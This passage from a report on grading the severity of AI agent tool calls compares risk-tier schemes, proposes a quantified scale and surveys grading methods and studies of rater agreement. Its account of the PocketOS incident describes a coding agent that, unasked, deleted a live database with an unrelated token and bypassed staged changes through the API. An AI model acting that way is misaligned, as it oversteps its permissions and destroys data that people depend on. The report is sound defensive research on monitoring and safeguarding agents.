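Six of the schemes below appeared earlier in this report. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) uses tiers R0 to R3 to help decide when a small AI model should hand an action to a larger one. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* gives each AI system as a whole a risk level, but separately requires human approval for certain actions. The grades are based on each scheme's own examples, or on its definitions if it has no examples. Where a scheme's wording fits two grades, both are listed with "or" between them.

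| Scheme, with its grades from lowest to highest | Customer email | $400 refund | Deleting the weekly meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: autonomous, notify, approve | Approve | Notify or approve | Notify or approve |
| Bahidika: T1 automatic, T2 notify, T3 approve, T4 forbid | T2 or T3 | T3 | T2 or T3 |
| Younesi: R0 to R3 | R2 | R2 | R3 |
| Li and colleagues: L1 to L5 | L3 or L4 | L3 or L4 | L4 |
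| *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*: 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Owiredu-Ashley: L0 to L6, if an attacker caused the action | L4 | L4 | L4 |
| IMDA: approval or none | Approval | Approval | Unclear |
| Stanford: approval or none | Approval | Approval | Approval |

The scales conflict most clearly over the refund and the deleted meeting. Younesi ranks the deletion higher because the top tier is for destructive or hard-to-reverse actions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* ranks the refund higher because its top tier is for money and credentials. The refund is the larger loss if someone can re-enter the meeting in two minutes, but deleting the recurring event could be far worse if it is the company's only reminder to file its taxes.

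The email shows the problem with treating every irreversible action as serious. Nobody can unsend an email, so every email would need approval under AWS's definition, read literally. Bahidika lists non-critical emails under T2 and external communications on a user's behalf under T3, and a routine customer email is both. The definition of T4 also includes anything "irreversible", which would forbid all emails, though the examples show that this isn't the intention.

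IMDA suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions and gives permanent deletions, sent communications and payments as examples. Elsewhere it treats scheduling a meeting as easy to reverse, so the weekly meeting could be classed as either reversible or irreversible. It also lists factors that affect impact separately from those that affect likelihood. Access to external systems is on both lists, because an agent with such access can do more damage and is easier to attack.

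Dayos, a company in IMDA's guidance, sorted its IT tickets into three tiers. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went in the lowest tier, 30% in the middle and 10% at the top. Dayos scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last criterion matters when assigning reviewers, but it shouldn't affect the severity grade, because an action does the same damage whether or not anyone has time to check it.

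The schemes also differ in whether they grade the tool or the call. Li and colleagues grade each tool once, whatever values an agent passes to it, which suits their purpose of choosing the tools to offer an agent before any call exists. Younesi grades the call with its values, so the same tool can get a low tier for a narrow search and a higher one for a bulk export. Grading the call is more useful for checking actions before they run, although Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations, not safety guarantees.

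None of the definitions used for the table contains a dollar amount, so a company using any of these schemes would have to add its own limit to separate a $400 refund from a $40,000 one.

### A scale with quantities in every tier

The scale below is for an imaginary online retailer that could easily absorb a $10,000 loss but might not survive one of several million.

| Tier | Money lost, including repairs and lost sales | Records lost for good or exposed | Harm to people | People or firms to whom the retailer breaks a legal duty |
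|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $100 | 0 | Under 5 hours of their time | 0 |
| 2 | $100 to under $10,000 | 1–99 | 5 to under 500 hours | 1–99 |
| 3 | $10,000 to under $1 million | 100–9,999 | 500 to under 50,000 hours, or one minor injury | 100–9,999, or one breach it must report to a regulator |
| 4 | $1 million or more | 10,000 or more | 50,000 hours or more, or one serious injury or death | 10,000 or more, or one breach that could stop it trading |

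An action's tier is the highest one it reaches in any column. As recommended earlier, the grader assumes that the confirmation step fails and counts only a reliable backup as a safeguard.

The limits equate a lost or exposed record with a loss of about $100, and value an hour of someone's time at $20. Those rates may be reasonable for delivery addresses and short delays, but a clinic would want a much higher figure for each patient record.

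A routine delivery email gets tier 1, because a mistake in it wastes a few minutes. If the agent attaches a file with 300 customers' details, the email gets tier 3. The $400 refund gets tier 2, as does deleting the weekly meeting if eight people each lose an hour before someone restores it.

The bulk deletion of 40,000 active accounts discussed earlier is tier 3 if there is a reliable backup, because the backup limits the loss to $30,000. Without one, the loss is $5 million and the deletion is tier 4.

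The retailer should also apply the scale to each agent's running total for the day. If an agent keeps issuing $400 refunds, the 25th brings the total to $10,000 and should be rated tier 3, even though the call looks the same as the first.

Each money limit is 100 times the one below, so a rough estimate is usually enough to choose a tier. But tier 3 covers both a $10,000 loss and a $900,000 one. Krisper would replace such tiers with estimated ranges of loss. The retailer can get much of the benefit by recording the grader's estimate next to the tier, and it can then compare that estimate with the actual loss if something goes wrong.

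A smaller company should lower the money limits, since $10,000 could ruin a sole trader. It has less reason to change the limits for harm to other people, because a data leak hurts customers just as much when the company is small.

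## Grading a particular action before it runs

Once a company has a severity scale, it can easily look up the tier for a $30,000 loss. It is harder to determine, before a tool call runs, whether the call could cost the company $30,000 or $5 million. Graders have five main methods, listed here from simplest to most demanding.

| Method | What it needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed label for each tool | The tool's name and description | Tiny and enormous uses of a tool get the same grade |
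| A rule over the tool and its values | The completed call | A value such as an ID doesn't show what it refers to |
| A lookup of what depends on the target | Current records of data, users and backups | The records are incomplete or out of date |
| A model asked to judge severity | The call, the relevant facts and the earlier steps | The model lacks a fact or misjudges it |
| A dry run or a simulated outcome | Software that supports it, or an accurate prediction | It shows only direct effects, or the prediction is wrong |

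### Why the tool's name isn't enough

Suppose an email tool has a command called "delete_messages", which takes a folder and an optional search filter. The command deletes one draft when run on the drafts folder with a filter for "lunch on Friday", but it deletes every message in the inbox when run there without a filter.

Any fixed label for this command will be wrong for one of those calls. Suppose 990 of 1,000 calls a day delete a single draft and the other 10 empty a folder. If the label is based on the worst call, all 1,000 go to review, 990 of them needlessly, but if it is based on the typical call, even the 10 that empty a folder run without review.

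Li and colleagues labeled thousands of tools from their names and descriptions, but they say their risk estimate doesn't determine whether a particular call is safe. Some descriptions were too vague even for a general label. When a researcher relabeled 150 of the tools without seeing the original labels, the larger disagreements were mostly about tools whose descriptions were unclear about their access to personal, financial or health data.

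Labels are least useful for general-purpose tools. Many coding agents have a tool that can run any terminal command, so the same tool can list the files in a folder or wipe the disk. A label is enough when every possible call has about the same worst case, as with a tool that can only fetch the weather forecast.

### Rules that check the values

A rule can grade a call by its values as well as the tool's name, so it can separate calls that a label on the tool would grade the same. For example, it can put refunds under $100 in tier 1 and those from $100 to under $10,000 in tier 2. Such rules are fast, and anyone can see why a call got its grade.

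Rules work best when a value directly measures the possible harm, as the amount of a refund does. Many values only identify what the action would affect. A filter for closed accounts might match 400 records or 40,000, and a storage ID doesn't show what is stored there.

An agent can also do the same thing in many ways, so a rule that matches the word "delete" would miss a command that overwrites every record with a blank. Some tools come with hints from their makers, such as a mark for destructive operations, but Younesi warns that these hints may not be trustworthy and recommends combining them with the company's own list.

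### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which lost its live database in nine seconds, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident. On Friday, 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing.

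1. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
3. It sent Railway a "volumeDelete" command with the volume's ID. Railway's system ran the command immediately, without asking for confirmation.
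4. The volume held the live database and its backups, so both disappeared.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

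*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Both he and Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

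Crane and Railway disagree on some details. Crane says customers couldn't limit a token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both sides agree that this token gave access to everything in the account and that the deletion took effect at once, which are the facts that matter most for a grader.

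Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why an agent acted, but Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, so the mix-up is plausible.

### The same deletion graded twice

Suppose a grader had used the imaginary retailer's four-tier scale to rate the deletion twice, first based on what the agent said it believed and then based on the facts.

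| | What the agent believed | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the volume | Test data | Live bookings and customer accounts |
| People who depended on it | PocketOS's developers | Rental firms and their customers |
| Newest backup known to be usable | Hardly matters | Three months old |
| Likely loss | A few hours of an engineer's time | Three months of bookings and new accounts |
| Tier | 1 or 2 | Probably 4 |

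Neither Crane nor Railway gives the number of bookings. If a dozen rental firms each took 10 bookings a day, they would have about 10,800 after 90 days. The scale puts the loss of 10,000 records in tier 4. With fewer bookings, the deletion would still be tier 3.

Both grades apply the scale correctly. The gap between them came from not knowing the deletion's reach, so more tiers or clearer definitions wouldn't have closed it. A second model that relied on the agent's description wouldn't have helped either, since it would also have graded the action as the deletion of a test volume. The grader needs to get facts about an action's reach from the hosting platform, not from the agent.

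The recovery doesn't make tier 4 too high, because a grader couldn't have counted the offsite copies as a reliable backup. Crane evidently didn't know about them, and Railway took more than a day to confirm that they would work.

At least one of the relevant facts was available in writing. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer that the company's documentation for this command included the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The same deletion made through Railway's website could have been undone within 48 hours. The severity therefore depended on how the agent sent the request as well as on what it deleted.

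Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced soon afterwards, on 1 May, that the 48-hour window now covered this command too. The same deletion, made with an identical call, might now cause an outage of a few hours and perhaps get tier 2 or 3. A company therefore has to review its grades when a supplier changes how a command works.

A similar case followed PocketOS. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. That time, the backups saved only part of the data.

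### Looking up what depends on the target

In a lookup, the grader checks the action's target in the systems that hold the facts about it. Before a deletion, the grader can count the records that match the filter, list the services that use the database, and find out when the last backup ran and whether the agent's token could delete that backup. None of these checks changes anything. For the bulk deletion discussed earlier, a count would return 40,000 accounts instead of the intended 400.

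Finding indirect effects is harder. *CCCE* (Parimi, 2026) describes a system for software updates that maps which projects and services depend on which packages. When a package changes, the system follows the links outwards and gives each affected project an impact score. It sends a change to a person if the project is critical, the change raises a security flag, or more than 10 services depend on it.

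The score shrinks with distance. Suppose the change has a severity of 0.8 and each link halves the score. Projects one, two and three links away then score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the system ignores scores below 0.15, it drops the third project, even if it is the payment system.

That discount makes sense for likelihood, because a fault is less likely to spread through three links than through one, but it makes less sense for severity, because an hour without payments costs the same however many links the fault passed through. A severity grader should follow the links without the discount and add up what would be lost. Parimi gives each project a weight for its importance, which may make up for some of the discount. But the system's demonstration consists of three example scenarios, so it isn't clear how often the system would miss something in practice.

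Any lookup depends on good records, but the records often have gaps. An accountant may download figures from a database every Monday even though nobody has listed that as a dependency. Problems also often appear in a different service from the one that was changed, as Rabobank's records showed.

The grader has to distinguish a target with no dependents from one with no records about it. An unknown volume should get a high tier until someone identifies it. The facts can also change between the lookup and the action. For a deletion, the application can guard against this by deleting only the records that the grader counted, instead of running the filter again.

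### When severity depends on earlier steps

A language model can assess risks that nobody wrote a rule for, such as whether an email's tone would offend a customer. It can also read the task, the documentation and the results of a lookup. But even a very accurate model will miss harm that depends on information it wasn't given.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but earlier steps make that action break company policy in only one of them. In one pair, the agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. The form contains only totals for groups of customers in the harmless version, but identifiable customers' purchase histories in the other.

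The other pairs vary in similar ways. An order notification goes either to the customer or to the wrong person, or an agent publishes a promotion with or without the required approval. In some pairs, the agent has drifted from what the user asked for.

A model that received only the final action and the policy caught 9% of the violations. When it also received the earlier steps and first worked out the relevant facts, such as what the form contained and who would receive it, it caught 96%. Four other models caught 7–13% under the first condition and 88–97% under the second.

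The gap is this large partly because Cong and colleagues chose and edited the tasks so that the final action would look harmless. The 9% is therefore not an estimate of how many violations graders catch in ordinary work, but it shows that a grader can't find this kind of harm by examining the final action more carefully.

Giving the grader the earlier steps isn't enough either. Cong and colleagues tried several common safeguards on the same violations:

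| Safeguard | Share of violations missed |
|---|---|
| Rules for each step | 100% |
| Rules that also use earlier steps | 92% |
| A model that judges the current action | 67% |
| GuardAgent, a model that reasons about the whole sequence | 39% |

The rules that used earlier steps had the necessary information but didn't extract the relevant facts. Before the model assigns a tier, it probably helps to ask it to list what data the action involves, where the data is going, who approved it and what the user asked for.

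Even with the best method, the main model wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless twins. If 10 of 1,000 actions broke a policy, a grader with those rates would flag about 10 violations and about 59 harmless actions, so only 14% of its flags would be right. Ordinary actions should be easier to grade than the twins, and in a separate check of a company's marketing agent, the false-alarm rate was 2.5%. At that rate, about 28% of the flags would be right.

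*LatentRiskBench* also tests only whether an action breaks a policy, not how much harm it does. Sending one customer's purchase history to a partner and sending 50,000 customers' histories would each count as one violation, so a severity grader would still have to count the customers affected.

### When small actions add up

The running total recommended earlier can catch high-tier harm from many small actions, but only after some of it has happened. Suppose an agent sends customer records to an outside address in batches of 90, each of which is tier 2 on the retailer's scale. The second batch brings the total to 180 records, which is tier 3, and the 112th brings it to 10,080, which is tier 4. By the time the total reaches a limit, the earlier batches have already been sent. If each agent has a separate total, ten agents can send records while each stays below the limit, and if the total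 resets every night, one agent can continue the next day. A second total for each database would help with both problems if it covered more than a day.

Some harms don't add up in this way. An agent might first delete the stored backups to save space and then delete 40,000 customer accounts. The first step loses no data while the live database is intact, so the grader could put it in tier 1. If the grader checked the backups before the agent deleted them, it would put the second deletion at $30,000, or tier 3, because engineers could have restored the accounts from those backups. The running total would be only $30,000, but the two steps together would cause a $5 million loss.

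Grading the whole plan in advance would give tier 4, and a reviewer could stop the agent before it deleted the backups. A fresh lookup before the second step would also show that the backups were missing, but too late to save them.

A plan's grade can be wrong because agents often don't know the exact values until they have run earlier steps. A plan to "remove duplicate accounts" might affect 12 accounts or 12,000. Agents also depart from their plans. At PocketOS, the agent improvised the deletion after an unexpected error, so a plan for its routine task would probably have looked harmless. The company would therefore need to grade the plan, then grade each call using current facts, and treat any destructive call missing from the plan as a reason to stop.

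### Dry runs

In a dry run, software reports what an action would do without doing it. Railway already had a similar feature called "staged changes." Abdelwahab explains that it collects a user's edits, such as adding a service or removing a database, and lists the differences. The edits take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard any of them first. The PocketOS agent bypassed this feature by sending its command directly to Railway's API.

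A dry run can be very accurate about direct effects because the software that would carry out the action also works out the result. But many tools don't offer one, and a payment or an email has no natural halfway stage. A dry run also covers only the system it runs in. It might list the removal of a database without showing that a dozen rental firms need it on Saturday morning.

Another option is to run the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. This can reveal effects that a list of changes would miss, such as a crash in another program. But the copy has to resemble the live system closely. If the sandbox contains only 50 test accounts, deleting all of them looks like a small loss, even if the same action would delete far more accounts on the live system.

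### Predicting the outcome with a model

When neither a dry run nor a sandbox is available, a model can predict what the action would do. An early example is ToolEmu (2023), which Li and colleagues describe as testing the consequences of tool calls in simulated environments. It was built to test agents before release. More recent systems predict the next action's effects while the agent is working, then use the prediction to decide whether to run it.

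These predictions can be poor even when the model has all the necessary information. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full state of a small software system, a tool call and the code that the call would run, and asked them to predict the exact state afterwards. The models were right 97–100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36–72% when the call made exactly one change, and no model exceeded 4% when it made five.

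This test is stricter than severity grading. One wrong timestamp made the whole prediction count as wrong, and some timestamps are impossible to predict without running the code. A grader can see that a call would delete about 40,000 accounts without predicting every field correctly. The models also ran without their reasoning modes, and much stronger models now exist.

But some errors would matter a lot to a grader. When a call changed five or more things, many models predicted no change, which would make a major action look harmless. Models also often predicted the tool's reply correctly but got the new state wrong, so a plausible "success" message is not evidence that the model got the effects right.

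The evidence on whether predictions make agents safer is mixed. *SafePred* (2026) reports good results for a system that predicts an action's consequences and checks them against safety policies. On a test of web agents, compliance with the policies rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. On tasks with long-term risks it rose from 93.2% to 100%, but a generic defence also reached 100%. The predictive system's main advantage there was that the agent completed 35% of the tasks, compared with 2.3% under the generic defence.

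In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models as agents on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. When a prediction could block an action, safety scores on the office tasks rose for all four models, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model and fell for the other three.

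They also replaced the predictions with other feedback to find out what was causing the improvement. These are the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the office tasks:

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

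The agent got the highest safety score with inverted predictions, but it completed hardly anything, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. It also scored higher with irrelevant text than with the normal predictions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from interrupting the agent and making it try again, whatever the feedback contains. A higher safety score is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, especially if the agent also gets less done.

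The sandbox result is more surprising, because that feedback came from running the action in a copy of the environment. It was no better for safety than a prediction, since the agent still broke rules in later steps. But this experiment measured how the agent used the feedback, and a person deciding whether to approve a deletion might use a sandbox result much better.

In a separate test on recorded tasks, several models caught far fewer of the risky steps when predicting more than one step ahead. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most steps were harmless.

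It also seems unwise to let the agent decide when to ask for a prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that agents given that choice asked for predictions in only 25–47% of office tasks, and one model never asked in the household tasks. They cite similar findings from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), in which agents either rarely used a simulator or misread its results. The agent at PocketOS was confident enough to guess, so it might not have asked for a simulation either.

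### Formal measures of irreversibility

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, have tried to define irreversibility mathematically. One measure, relative reachability, compares the states an agent could still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing. Suppose a folder holds three files, each of which can be present or absent, and the agent can delete files but not restore them. At first the agent can reach all 2³ = 8 possible states. After it deletes one file, it can reach only four, so a simple version of the measure gives the deletion a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. The calculation is easy for three files, but a database of 40,000 accounts, each present or absent, has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 12,042 digits. The calculation also requires knowing what every possible action would do, including actions by people outside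 the company, such as a customer who has already read an email. Even then, the simple version gives the same score to deleting a shopping list and deleting the only copy of a contract, so someone would still have to decide how much each state matters.

### Matching the method to the call

The more demanding methods take more time and money, so it makes sense to use them only where a simpler one can't settle the grade. Cong and colleagues' method for working out the facts from earlier steps typically added 0.43 seconds and cost $0.0028 per action. Most companies could afford that, at $28 for 10,000 actions, but a delay on every step would slow an agent down. Predictions that could block an action required much more processing. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, they multiplied the amount of text the models processed by about 6.3 on office tasks and 3.2 on household tasks.

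Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions with outside effects before they run, and checking lower-risk internal ones later or by sampling. For a deletion, it is usually best to start with a lookup, because the number of records and the date of the last backup may be enough to set the tier without a model. Reading data rarely needs more than a label, but the application should still record what the agent read, because if the agent later sends an email, the grader may need to know whose data could be in it.

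## Whether graders agree, and whether models grade well

Two graders can assign the same action different tiers, or agree on a tier and both be wrong. For example, any graders who trusted the agent's account of the PocketOS deletion would have graded it incorrectly. Most studies of graders measure agreement among people, or between models and people. Few can check whether the agreed grade was correct, because that requires knowing how much harm the action would have done.

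Agreement is still worth measuring because it limits how accurate graders can be. If two graders give different tiers to 40% of actions, at least one of them is wrong on each of those actions, so their average error rate is at least 20%.

### What people agree on

Three studies had several people independently judge each agent action. In *AURA-Eval*, three people labeled each case by whether the action was safe and which of six types it was (such as carrying out the request or refusing it). They also rated, on a four-level scale, how fully the agent's written reasoning recognised the risk.

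*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied phone agents at risky moments, such as a screen that asks for payment before a download. Two experts decided whether the agent took the safe action, took the unsafe one or did nothing useful. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators read a run of 56 actions in which an agent fixed a software bug, and marked where someone should have stepped in.

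| What people judged | Cases | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an action was safe (*AURA-Eval*) | 84 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Type of action (*AURA-Eval*) | 77 | 78.4% | 0.73 |
| How fully the agent recognised the risk (*AURA-Eval*) | 82 | 63.8% | 0.51 |
| Phone agent's choice, typical outputs (Tang, Zhang and colleagues) | 158 | 86.1% | 0.78 |
| Phone agent's choice, borderline outputs (Tang, Zhang and colleagues) | 40 | 85.0% | 0.75 |
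| When to step in (Modgil) | 56 | 72.6% | 0.05 |

The last column gives kappa for the phone study and Krippendorff's alpha for the others. Alpha is a similar measure that works with more than two graders.

Modgil's three annotators agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance. Of the 56 actions, 23 got a flag from at least one annotator, but only six got two flags and none got three. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18, where a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

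Raw agreement can be high even when graders disagree about which actions need someone to step in. Modgil's best-matched pair gave the same answer for 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%, which matches the phone experts' rate. But in 45 of those 48 cases, they agreed that nobody needed to step in. They agreed on three of the 11 actions that at least one of them flagged.

People seem to agree well on narrow questions about what an agent did, such as whether it paid for a subscription without asking, and less well on questions of degree or timing. When to interrupt a struggling agent depends partly on the annotator's patience, and this agent did eventually fix the bug, so an annotator who let it continue wasn't clearly wrong. Hard cases seem to reduce agreement less than vague questions do, since the phone experts agreed almost as well on borderline outputs, though 40 is a small sample. The timing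 result is also weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one run and three people.

Labels can depend as much on the instructions as on the annotator. One of Modgil's annotators at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil discarded those labels and explained that flags should be rare, and the same person then flagged at most 15 on the second attempt.

### How often graders differ by more than one tier

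Two graders who are one tier apart may have made similar estimates that fall on different sides of a limit. A gap of two tiers is more serious because, on the imaginary retailer's scale, it could mean that one grader expects a loss of less than $100 and the other expects a loss of at least $10,000.

Li and colleagues labeled tools from two collections. UltraTool's descriptions are rather abstract, while Seal-Tools' descriptions follow a more standard format. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents, includes repeated human ratings, from 0 to 3, of how risky an agent's tool calls were.

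| Graders | Levels | Same grade | More than one level apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models on UltraTool (Li and colleagues) | 5 | 45.7% | 16.6% |
| Three models on Seal-Tools (Li and colleagues) | 5 | 84.4% | 10.8% |
| A person compared with the final labels (Li and colleagues) | 5 | 60.0% | 22.7% |
| Repeated human ratings (*AgentBoundary*) | 4 | 91.5% | 8.3% |

Between 8% and 23% of the grades were therefore more than one level apart. The human raters in *AgentBoundary* appear to agree the most, but when they disagreed, they almost always differed by at least two levels on a four-level scale. They were probably disagreeing about whether there was a serious risk at all.

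Studies often count grades within one level of each other as agreement, which is an easy test if most grades are low. About 94% of the tools in the study by Li and colleagues got L1 or L2, so a grader that gave every tool L2 would be within one level of at least that share of the labels. The researcher who relabeled 150 of the tools was within one level on only 77.3% of them. The researcher's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses but corrects for chance, was 0.36.

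Some disagreements come from gaps in the definitions. Sufi, who co-wrote the five reversibility classes described earlier, reviewed the draft labels of 148 tools. Waghmare and Sufi report that 75 of the reviewed grades matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The draft put 31 of the sampled tools in the class for actions that the same user or agent can fully undo, but the review put only two there.

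The review wasn't independent, because Sufi approved an AI model's suggestions in batches for 139 of the tools. The review and the draft differed because they were based on different assumptions about whether an outsider might already have seen the change, who would have to restore the data, and whether to count possible failures. A company can settle all three in writing before grading begins.

Graders may agree much more often when they answer detailed questions instead of choosing a severity level directly. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases made by agents. Eight people from universities and industry rated 25 of these threats, with each person seeing 15. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its severity level from the answers. Two people's answers about the same threat led to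 the same level 92.3% of the time.

Alpha was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect. Answering 21 questions is far too slow when someone is waiting for a tool call, but it could work for setting each tool's default tier in advance.

### How consistently security analysts score the same flaw

Eleven of those 21 questions come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security analysts have used for years to grade software flaws. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, such as whether the attack works over a network and whether it needs a user to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a rating from "none" to "critical". Analysts still grade inconsistently, even though CVSS breaks severity into smaller questions.

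Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users, who had an average of 6.5 years of experience with the system, to score four flaws each. The worst results were for a question called Scope, which asks whether an attack can affect anything beyond the flawed component, much as a grader of agent actions asks about reach. For each of the five flaws tested on this question, about 60% of users said no and 40% said yes. The official examples give the correct answer as yes for two of the flaws and no for the other three, so the majority was wrong about two of them.

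Other disagreements were about wording more than facts. One flaw let an attacker take over a computer when someone opened a malicious PDF. About 60% of users called this a local attack, because the fault is in the program that opens the file, and 40% called it a network attack, because the file usually arrives by email. Both groups seem to have understood the attack, which the official guidance classifies as local.

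Participants' years of experience made no difference to how many answers they got right. Those who used the official documents while scoring did better, but 30% of all participants had never read them.

Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one flaw a different severity rating. Counting ratings instead of people, 51 of 118 changed (43%). Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the users were inconsistent rather than stricter or more lenient overall. Everyday scoring is probably steadier, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose flaws and questions that experts had found troublesome, and analysts usually know more about a flaw than a short description gives.

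But published scores also conflict. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores in the US government's National Vulnerability Database with those from the companies and other organisations that register flaws. Of the 43,997 flaws scored by both, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores. Some conflicts are legitimate, because one company may ship the same software with extra protection that makes the flaw less dangerous.

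That explanation works less well when a single organisation's answers are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, weakness type and product. In 75 of the groups, Microsoft answered the CVSS questions differently for different flaws. Technical details missing from the descriptions may account for some of these differences. Consistency has improved since 2025.

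Inconsistent scores also cause problems when they are used to train a model. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy can drop by 40% when a model trained on one organisation's scores predicts another's. They suggest the model may learn the organisation's appetite for risk instead of severity. A company that trains a grader on one cautious reviewer's past decisions is likely to have the same problem.

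### How closely models match people

Most tests of models that judge tool calls report a single agreement figure from a small sample, according to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026). The results vary enough between tasks that one figure isn't very informative.

In *AURA-Eval*, the majority vote of five models matched the human label for 66 of 84 safety judgements (78.6%). When all five models agreed, they matched it 97.4% of the time. The researchers deliberately included cases on which the models were split, so the majority vote would probably match human labels more often on ordinary cases. Disagreement between models therefore seems to be an easy and useful way to decide when to ask a person.

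Owiredu-Ashley got better results on a seven-level severity scale. Three models graded 188 recorded runs, and their grades exactly matched the reference grades in 86%, 90% and 97% of the runs. Half of the runs were harmless, which made the task easier, and the reference grades came from a program applying one researcher's fixed rules rather than from measured harm.

Models do best on concrete questions, as people do. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares models' judgments with the majority vote of three people on 200 cases from coding agents. The models agreed well with people on whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have or used too many resources. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

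The evidence is mixed on whether models grade too low or too high, so a company can't rely on shifting every grade by one tier to correct them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), a model and an independent person sorted 150 tools into those that read, those that write and those that administer a system. They agreed on 82%, with a kappa of 0.70. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model chose "write" and the person chose the more powerful "administer". The researcher who checked Li and colleagues' labels was also more cautious than the models in the larger disagreements.

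But *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found the opposite when people checked 60 tools that two models had labeled. Whenever the people and the models disagreed about whether a tool was destructive, the models had labeled it destructive and the people thought the action was reversible or harmless. Owiredu-Ashley's three models also graded too high more often than too low. The direction of the error probably depends on the scale and the instructions, so a company has to measure it for its own grader.

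A model's judgments can also vary between runs. Modgil asked a Claude model to mark where the agent should have stepped back and considered alternatives. It flagged six of the 56 actions in one run and 13 in another with the same settings. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, never flagged anything.

### Severe actions graded as low risk

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal state just before a tool call and predict whether the call is low, medium or high risk. The researchers tested them on about 1,000 calls for each of two models.

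| Model | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of calling everything low risk | High-risk calls graded as low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 90.3% | 88.8% | 17 of 69 |
| Gemma | 88.5% | 86.7% | 21 of 89 |

The third column comes from the published counts. The classifiers were less than two percentage points more accurate than a grader that rates every call "low", but they were much more useful because they identified about 70% of the high-risk calls. However, they put about a quarter of the high-risk calls in the lowest tier, where a company would probably let them run without review.

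An error of one tier is often tolerable, since a tier 4 action graded as tier 3 may still get some review. The average error is therefore less useful than a count of the most severe actions graded into a tier that nobody reviews.

### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

If a model can recognise a dangerous action, it might seem that the agent could grade its own calls. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 risky situations. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers tested each model in three ways:

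1. They described the situation and the action in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. Every model said yes more than 98% of the time.
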